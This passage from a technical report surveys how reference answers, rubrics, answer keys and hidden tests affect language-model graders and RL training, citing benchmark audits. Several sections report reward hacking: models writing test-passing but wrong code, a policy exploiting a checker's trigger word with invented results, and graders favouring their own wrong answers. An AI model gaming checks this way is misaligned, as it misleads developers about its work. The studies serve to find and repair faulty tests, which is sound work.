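Putting a reference in the prompt is not always enough. Shi and colleagues compared several prompts, and their 11 graders averaged as follows:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Reference written by the grader itself | 73.3% |
| More detailed prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
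| GPT-4o reference, with little guidance on its use | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o reference, with instructions for using it | 79.1% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in who wrote the reference. Replacing the grader's own answer with one from a much stronger model added less than a point. Another five points came from instructing the grader to check facts against the reference, work out why the reference was a good response, and mark down material that went beyond it.

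Shi and colleagues emphasise a gain of 6.8 points over the standard prompt. But their final prompt has better general instructions as well as a reference answer. Its gain over the more detailed prompt, which has most of those instructions but no reference, is 5.4 points, a fairer estimate of what the reference added.

The Vibe-Eval results are similar. Guidelines alone barely helped Gemini Flash, but adding them to the reference raised its correlation from 0.49 to 0.57. Most details in a reference response don't matter, and a grader without guidelines has to guess which ones do. For example, another good three-sentence summary of an article may share little of the reference's wording.

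Instructions can also bias a grader. A grader told to discourage anything that goes beyond the reference will penalise a response that is better than the reference. This did little harm when older models wrote the responses and GPT-4o wrote the references, but it would do more if the policy had become better than whatever wrote the references.

Shi and colleagues also tried references from weaker models. In one test on four of the five datasets, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.0% without a reference, 73.1% with references from Tulu 2 7B and 73.5% with references from GPT-4o. The weaker model's references produced almost all of the gain, so GPT-4o's superior knowledge can't have been the main benefit, at least for this grader. It may have been enough to see an adequate example of what the request calls for. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the references from Tulu 2 7B made almost no difference.

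GPT-4o gained less than a point from references it had written, even with the full instructions. On deliberately misleading pairs, its accuracy was 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% after an expert who hadn't seen the responses revised some of them. This is weak evidence that better references help a strong grader, because the researchers chose for revision 23 cases that GPT-4o had previously judged wrongly, and the scores on those cases could hardly get worse.

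### Biases that a reference does and doesn't reduce

Language model graders tend to favour long responses, neat formatting and their own writing. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues counted how many of Gemini Pro's mistakes on Vibe-Eval a grader would also have made by following only one of these preferences.

| Preference | Share of errors without privileged information | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 73.3% | 63.6% |
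| Its own response | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| More formatting | 20.0% | 9.1% |

Length and formatting explained a smaller share of the remaining errors, but self-preference explained about the same share as before. Total errors presumably fell, since the grader became more accurate, so it may still have made fewer mistakes in favour of its own responses. The percentages would also fit totals as small as 30 errors without the information and 11 with it, so small differences between them mean little.

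Krumdick and colleagues measured self-preference differently, by comparing how often graders passed their own wrong responses and those of other models. Graders passed their own more often in every condition. Human-written references narrowed the gap, but references the grader had written itself made it wider than it was with no reference. This is a practical problem when the policy also writes the references and grades the responses. A mistake the model tends to make can then appear in both the response and the reference, and the grader is likely to accept it.

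### Better verdicts in training

Better grading should produce a better policy. Shi and colleagues tested this with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which graded their own answers. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote a reference answer for each of the 60,000 prompts, for about 40 dollars in total.

In the first stage, the small models learned to imitate the references. In the second, each model wrote five responses to every prompt and graded them by comparing them in pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trained the model on the best and worst of the five, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The training versions differed in whether the model had the reference when it graded.

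The table gives scores on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a strong language model compares the policy's responses with GPT-4's.

| Second stage | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Self-grading without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Self-grading with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
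| Separate trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Self-grading with references did about as well as a reward model that other researchers trained on preference data. But self-grading alone produced most of the improvement. On AlpacaEval, Llama gained 13.6 points without references and a further 5.6 with them. Qwen's extra 2.3 points on Arena-Hard are within the margin of error. The references helped most with coding and mathematics, where a question is more likely to have a definite right answer.

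Repeating the experiment with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave an extra 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Because the results vary so much, the direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size.

The experiment also differs from the setup this report mainly covers. The policy had already trained on the references, so they were not hidden from it. And the model graded only one batch of responses, written before the second stage began, so the policy could not try new responses against the grader and learn which mistakes got through. The result shows that more accurate verdicts make better training data, but not that a weak grader stays accurate when a policy is trained against it with reinforcement learning.

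### When the reference contradicts the grader

A reference answer helps most when the grader would otherwise get the answer wrong, but only if the grader uses the reference instead of its own answer. If it doesn't, it will reject correct answers from the policy and may reward answers that repeat its own mistake. Training with GRPO would then amplify that mistake.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders follow a reference that conflicts with what they have learned. They took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. A random swap used another answer of the same general type from the dataset, and a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. They kept only swaps that the graders themselves considered wrong.

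Each question had one response that matched the original answer and one that matched the swapped answer. The grader was told to judge against the reference it was given, so with a swapped reference it should accept the factually wrong response and reject the true one. A grader that rejected everything would score 50%.

These are the results for six of the 13 graders on SciQ, a set of school-level science questions:

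| Grader | Random swap: original → swapped reference | Plausible swap: original → swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.5% → 57.2% | 93.7% → 78.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

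With the original references and random wrong answers, Qwen 2.5 7B graded as well as GPT-5. For short answers that are easy to tell apart, this supports the illustrative model's assumption that weak and strong graders compare a response with a correct key about equally well.

When the reference answer was randomly swapped, most graders stopped following it. GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the responses that matched the swapped reference. Greater model size didn't help, and Qwen 2.5 72B did far worse than the 7B model. The drops were largest on SciQ, probably because the models know basic science well. The graders followed the reference more readily on questions about facts that change quickly.

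The thinking version of Qwen 3 30B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, was much better than the ordinary version at accepting responses that matched the swapped reference (94.4% against 14.7%). But it was somewhat worse at rejecting the true answer when the reference contradicted it (74.6% against 83.9%). For Qwen 3 4B, thinking raised overall accuracy only from 54.7% to 58.3%. It usually accepted responses that matched the reference, but it usually accepted the true answer too.

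Asking a grader to reason step by step does not replace training it to reason. When GPT-4o had to explain itself before grading, its drop on SciQ after a random swap grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, so it rejected the response that matched the reference. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points.

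In these tests, the grader is right to reject a wrong reference, such as Bing Russell. The case that matters for a weak grader is the reverse, where the reference is right and the grader is wrong. A model is also probably much surer of what it knows about Shere Khan than of its wrong answer to a difficult accounting question, so it may give up the wrong answer more easily. The smaller drops after plausible swaps suggest that the absurdity of many random swaps accounts for part of the effect.

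Another of Lee and colleagues' comparisons comes closer to the real case. They selected questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the dataset's, then tested the grader once with each answer as the reference. If graders usually insisted on their own answers, they should have done clearly worse with the dataset's, but the difference was close to zero. This is encouraging, although the paper reports only the difference for this comparison, so accuracy could have been low in both conditions. Some of the disagreements are also matters of wording, such as "separationism" in the dataset and "secularism" from GPT-4o.

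Krumdick and colleagues' results on questions the graders had answered wrongly are more direct evidence, because the references there were correct. GPT-4o could not have reached a kappa of 0.80 on those questions if it had usually trusted its own answer. The experiment can't show whether the lower kappas for Yi 1.5 34B and Qwen 2.5 7B mean that they sometimes trusted theirs, or only that they were worse at comparing long answers.

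Following the reference is not always right either. Krumdick and colleagues found a few cases in which a grader noticed that the reference was wrong and still judged the response correctly. A grader that follows references as closely as GPT-5 did in the swap tests would also apply a wrong answer key, so whether this is desirable depends on how often the keys in real training data are wrong.

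## Whether answer keys and hidden tests are correct

Companies publish few of the answer keys and tests they train models on, so researchers have mostly looked for errors in public benchmarks, where error rates may differ from those in training data. Benchmark authors probably check their work more carefully, because other people will compare scores on their benchmarks, but they also choose harder tasks, where mistakes are easier to make.

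### Tests taken from a project's history

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from issues and pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. An issue is a post reporting a problem with a program. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, in this case one that fixes the problem and adds new tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but neither the fix nor the tests.

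OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests, and a solution has to pass both:

- **FAIL_TO_PASS** tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. They check that the problem has gone.
- **PASS_TO_PASS** tests pass both before and after the original fix. They check that the solution hasn't broken anything else.

This method takes little work because the tests already exist, and the original fix proves that at least one solution can pass them. But the developer wrote the tests to check that particular fix, so the tests may depend on details that other correct solutions don't share. They may also cover only the cases the developer had in mind, which would let an incomplete solution pass.

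One task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" option. The developers decided to retire the option, and their test requires a warning whose exact wording they settled on while discussing the pull request. The model isn't shown that discussion. It would fail the test if it made the option work, even though that would be a reasonable response to the issue.

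OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. These figures are probably too high, because one reviewer's objection was enough to flag a task. OpenAI then selected 500 tasks that had passed the screening and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

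### Faults that survived the screening

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

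They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task is to build a tool that reads Python's type hints, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A solution that gives this function another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

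OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 passed consistently. Their tests can't be rejecting every correct solution, but they could still be accepting wrong ones.

As a model improves, faulty tests cause a larger share of its failures. Suppose that 5% of tasks have tests that no correct solution can pass, and that a model solves 80% of the others. It then fails 24% of all tasks, and the faulty tests cause about a fifth of those failures. If the model improves until it solves 95% of the sound tasks, the same faulty tests cause about half of its failures.

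OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the hidden material, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over up to 15 turns to try to get them to recall the tasks. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 wrote out one fix exactly after being given a short piece of the description.

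Remembering a software project can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. If a developer trained a model on this task, the reward would favour remembering the project over solving the problem.

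### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks from public and private projects, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that began with an automated check of the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. The check flagged 286 tasks for closer review.

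Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In the first review, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

The faults fall into four groups. The last column is an inference from OpenAI's descriptions.

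| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't give | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out requirements that the solver couldn't reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False credit |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |

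The 30% describes the whole set much better than the 59.4% from the earlier audit, because the automated check covered every public task. The 30% could still be too low, since nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the check did not flag. Low-coverage tests are particularly easy to miss, because a model that benefits from one appears to have succeeded. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review did so in only 4.1%.

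### Tests that accept wrong solutions

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write changes that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing change and the original fix on the same new inputs. For 11 tasks (22.4%), the tests had accepted a change that behaved differently from the original fix. One such change worked only for the exact file names in the test.

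When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the attempts, the figure rose to 57.8%, so the result depends on the attacking model as well as on the tests. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary training, because the attacking models had access to the tests they had to pass, which a policy doesn't, and because behaving differently from the original fix is not always wrong. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs that the issue describes were counted.

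Rajan's check of actual training data is more informative about false credit. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and that other researchers had used to train an open coding agent. All 873 differed from the original fix, and 19.4% behaved differently from it on cases described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 solutions to be wrong. A second model's review confirmed most of these and marked others as wrong, which would bring the total to 10.5%. No person labeled the cases, so the exact figure is uncertain, but some solutions with serious faults clearly passed the tests, including a login component with its security checks removed.

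### Wrong answers in the key

Answer keys can contain errors too, even when experts wrote them.

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch released a corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the original 350 problems had errors, and that Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

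These numbers cover both wrong answers and badly stated questions, which Epoch's changelog doesn't separate. Either fault can leave the grader with a key that doesn't fit the question. If only 58% of keys had been right, they would have helped a weak grader only a little. In the simple accuracy model above, such keys raise the accuracy of a grader that can't solve any of the problems from 55% to about 60%.

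Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects, has similar problems. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with the scientific literature and concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts who originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully.

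Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts examined each question, several AI models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether to keep it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the worked explanation, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong keys. When the answer itself was at fault, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete or unclear.

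On text questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. The original version had apparently marked many good answers wrong. But part of the increase may come from the review method, because the reviewers could see the models' answers, and disagreement between the models and the key was one reason to examine a question. They would therefore be more likely to find errors that had lowered the models' scores than errors that had raised them.

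One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the second model should accept a proposal if both models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics processors introduce tiny numerical differences. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is what the theory implies. An engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware might have defended the original answer. Even in technical subjects, the correct answer sometimes depends on an assumption that the question doesn't state.

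### Failures in matching

A grader can have the right key and still fail to recognise a correct answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) took 4,990 correct mathematics answers and rewrote them without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop or writing a fraction in another form. Four rule-based checkers then compared each rewritten answer with the original. Rejecting a rewritten answer was always an error, so nobody had to judge the results. Together with some deliberately wrong answers, the test produced 307,420 verdicts.

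| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The last two rows show settings of the same widely used program, and the two gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answers. In the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. The program accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The second checker in the table never rejected an equivalent answer that it could read, and whenever it failed, it gave no verdict.

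That checker also accepted some wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none when the value was smaller. An average error rate would not show that these errors depend on the size of the correct value.

Xin's percentages depend on which rewrites were chosen, and real responses won't contain them in the same proportions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of about 226,000 real responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Most of these errors should be easy to fix by changing the checker or telling the policy how to write its answer. Using a language model to compare responses with the reference would also help with formatting, though the model may disregard a reference that conflicts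 with its own answer.

### How the main error changes as the policy improves

The effect of a test's errors depends on how good the policy is. Suppose a set of tests accepts 5% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of right ones, and the policy writes 1,000 solutions.

| Tasks the policy solves | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Share of credits that are false | Share of rejections that are false |
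|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 25 | 475 | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 10 | 190 | 1% | 30% |

When the policy solves 10% of tasks, a third of the rewarded solutions are wrong. When it solves 80%, almost all the rewarded solutions are right, but so are 30% of the rejected ones. The tests are the same in every row, but a stronger policy produces fewer wrong solutions for them to accept and more right solutions for them to reject. False rejections outnumber false credits once the policy solves more than a third of tasks.

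GRPO can give both kinds of error a large effect on training. If the policy can't solve a task at all, and the tests err independently on each of the 16 responses in the group, there is a 56% chance that at least one wrong solution passes. If exactly one passes, it gets the advantage of 3.87 from the earlier example. When the policy instead solves the task every time, there is an 81% chance that the tests reject at least one of the 16 correct solutions. If they reject exactly one, its advantage is −3.87, and the policy learns to avoid a valid way of solving the task.

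Early in training, it is therefore most useful for a developer to check a sample of the solutions that passed, while later it makes more sense to check the ones that failed. OpenAI's first audit is an example of the later check, since it began with the tasks that a capable model kept failing.

Unlike this example, real tests tend to make the same error every time. If a test requires a function name that nobody could guess, every correct solution fails and the task only wastes computing time. A test does harm when some correct solutions pass and others fail, because the policy then learns whatever separates them, such as naming functions the way the original developers did.

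### What the errors do to training

If errors are random, their effect is fairly easy to work out. Let a be the rate of false credit and b the rate of false rejection. A wrong response earns an average reward of a, and a right one earns 1 − b. The difference between them is:

J = 1 − a − b

Under GRPO, this difference drives learning. For the tests in the example, J is 0.85, so the useful difference shrinks by 15%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes from theory and experiments that random errors mostly slow training as long as J is above zero. At zero the policy stops improving, and below zero it gets worse. The experiments also suggest that crediting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting correct ones at the same J.

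Training can tolerate quite a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write code and randomly corrupted the rewards of whole groups of responses. Corrupting up to 20% of the groups lowered the final reward by less than one percentage point. But the paper doesn't claim that training can tolerate persistent errors, such as those from a wrong answer key, which recur every time the question comes up.

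Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined earlier reports that a policy could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these and trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the 12,769 problems that remained. It scored 9.0% lower on a standard mathematics test than a model trained on correct answers, and did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

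The wrong answers came from the policy's own starting model, so they were mistakes the policy already tended to make. With these answers as the key, the policy's average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers, because the wrong ones were easier to match. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the wrong key was working better. The same could happen if a developer had the policy, or a closely related model, write the answer key.

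Zhu and Kang also tested errors that occurred naturally. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries, and found that 372, or 62%, needed correction. They then trained five models on both versions, and accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original examples than with the corrected ones. The models went through this small set ten times, which may have made the errors more influential than they would be in a large dataset. The result is still good evidence that faulty keys can do harm, because people had actually made these errors.

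*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no harm from weak tests. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 simple programming tasks, rewarding some with the original tests (about three per task) and others with a separate set of about 105 tests per task. In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. Zhang registered the main analysis before running it, which makes it less likely that he picked a favourable comparison.

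The two results may differ because a weak test accepts some wrong solutions but still rewards correct ones, while a wrong key rejects correct ones. In Zhang's experiment, only about half of the solutions that passed the weak tests and failed the stronger ones were actually wrong, and their share did not grow during training. His models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. A more capable policy might learn to look for gaps in the tests.

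In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show what can happen if a policy finds such a gap. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. In one version, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of otherwise normal answers, and its accuracy improved, but less than with a sound checker.

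False rejections were less harmful. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a certain formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as with a sound checker. The punctuation errors that Xin found may cause a similar delay. Egashira and colleagues also found that the checker's error rate at the start of training does not predict the outcome. A rare error can be worse than a common one if the policy can learn to trigger it. The faults were artificial, but the results suggest that a developer needs to know which errors a checker makes as well as how often it makes them.

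### Using stronger models to find the faults

People who think prepared material can replace a grader's ability can reasonably reply to these findings that the material can be corrected. OpenAI argues that faults have recently become easier to find because capable models can inspect the tests, the code and earlier attempts in detail. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath began with an AI-assisted review. Such a review also needs far less computing power than grading, so a developer can use an expensive model once on each task and a cheap one for the millions of verdicts during training.

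Faulty tests are harder to repair than to find. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the wrong solutions he had found, but 61.9% of those tests failed on the original fix. Adding them would have made the benchmark reject correct solutions instead of accepting wrong ones. He also had a language model judge whether the new tests blocked the wrong solutions. He could check 61 of its "yes" judgments by running the code, and 30 of those were wrong.

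Running the code solves much of this problem. A new test is useful if the original fix passes it and the wrong solution fails it, and a computer can check both without judgement. Using this requirement, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in the coding agent's training data. He also reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro have repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task. He then tried to get wrong solutions past the tests for 100 tasks from the repaired version and succeeded on 23.

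Answer keys are harder to repair than hidden tests because there is often no code to run. A reviewer has to solve the problem independently or follow someone else's solution closely enough to trust it. Zhai and colleagues used outside experts, their own specialists and several leading models, but still couldn't settle 28% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

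## Whether criteria can be written for open-ended tasks

Graders usually judge medical advice, legal opinions and essays against a rubric, and someone has to decide what goes into it.

### Turning an answer into a checklist

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. For each question, the model received a reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria. It labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake or omission). The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

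One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 units from his weight and blood values. It then recommends giving only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. These are four of the seven criteria that GPT-4o wrote, in shortened form:

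| Label | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Essential | Recommends about 150 units over the first four hours |
| Important | Explains that a partial dose avoids overcorrection |
| Optional | Mentions that the blood values indicate severe acidosis |
| Pitfall | Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection |

A grader that knows no medicine can check a response for the figure 150. But another Essential criterion requires the formula that gives 780. That formula comes from the reference answer, which shows only one good way to respond, so a response that reached the same safe dose by a different route would lose those points.

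A rubric can also contain much more than its reference. For a question about boric acid, the reference answer is one sentence saying that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, but the rubric has seven criteria. Most come from the question or from o3-mini's own knowledge, so the reference doesn't support them. One requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that o3-mini copied from the question.

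Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the grader judges each criterion separately and a program computes a weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. In the implicit version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the response one score from 1 to 10.

Pitfall criteria need careful wording in the explicit version. According to the paper, a good response should satisfy these criteria and so earn their weight. The pitfall in the table is worded the other way round, so a grader that took it literally would reward a response for leaving out the warning.

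### What the rubrics added in training

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The implicit version worked best. On HealthBench, it produced a policy that scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a grader that gave scores from 1 to 10 without any guidance. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench responses, so part of the larger gain may come from the policy learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions are multiple-choice.

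A second experiment used separate HealthBench prompts for training and testing. This allowed model-written rubrics to be compared with physicians' rubrics for the same conversations.

| What the grader had during training | Policy's score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
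| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that o3-mini wrote without a reference helped about as much as a reference answer did. In a similar test, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was no larger than the policy, gave 31.9%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the grader what to look at, even when the rubric contains no expert knowledge. The reference answers added about four more points. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance.

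Gunjal and colleagues also varied the size of the grader, using medical questions and model-written rubrics. The next table shows the score of the policy trained with each grader.

| Grader | Score without a rubric | Score with a rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 points |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 points |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 points |

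The smallest grader gained the most from a rubric, and with one it trained a better policy than the 32B grader did without one. This supports the view that a rubric written in advance can substitute for ability in the grader. But the gains don't vary consistently with size, and the 14B grader gained almost nothing.

The researchers also tested graders on 3,027 pairs of medical responses. One response in each pair had a clinician's approval, and the other was a version of it that o3 had deliberately made worse. Rubrics improved accuracy at every grader size and helped small graders most. The test probably overstates how much rubrics help, because the approved response appears to be the same text from which the model wrote the criteria.

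### What it takes for experts to write them

Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took part in the project. It also analyses the data that OpenAI collected to check its grader, which contain 60,896 judgments by physicians of whether a response met a particular criterion. The data cover 34 criteria, usually with two judgments for each combination of response and criterion.

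OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", F1 combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the two scores. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would usually be right, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. Between physicians, macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

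*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, uses far more detailed rubrics. It asks AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors and kept it from the agents. Each rubric is a tree that divides the work into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 such requirements, an average of 416 per paper.

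Each rubric took an expert several full days to create, and the process from first reading to final approval took weeks. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

The grader's verdicts were compared with human marks on attempts at five papers. The model o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 and cost about 66 dollars per attempt. GPT-4o-mini cost 8 dollars but reached only 0.59, little better than the 0.49 from random guessing, even though it had hundreds of precise criteria from the people who did the original work.

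These costs are manageable for an evaluation but not for training. At 66 dollars per response, grading a single training step of the size DeepSeek used, with 512 responses, would cost almost 34,000 dollars. Starace and colleagues report that a version that grades only the code costs about 10 dollars, and that in early results another method cuts the full cost tenfold. Prices have also changed since 2025.

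Criteria are also easier to write for PaperBench than for many open-ended tasks, because the published results show which findings the agent should reproduce, however it organises its work.

### Whether a model can write the rubric instead

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared expert-written and model-written rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the resulting rubrics have four to six criteria. Model graders then chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human-written rubric.

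| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

GPT-4o-mini with human-written rubrics was 13 points more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, with rubrics it wrote itself. When both used the human-written rubrics, Gemini 3 Pro was 9 points more accurate. Results with reference answers often followed the same pattern.

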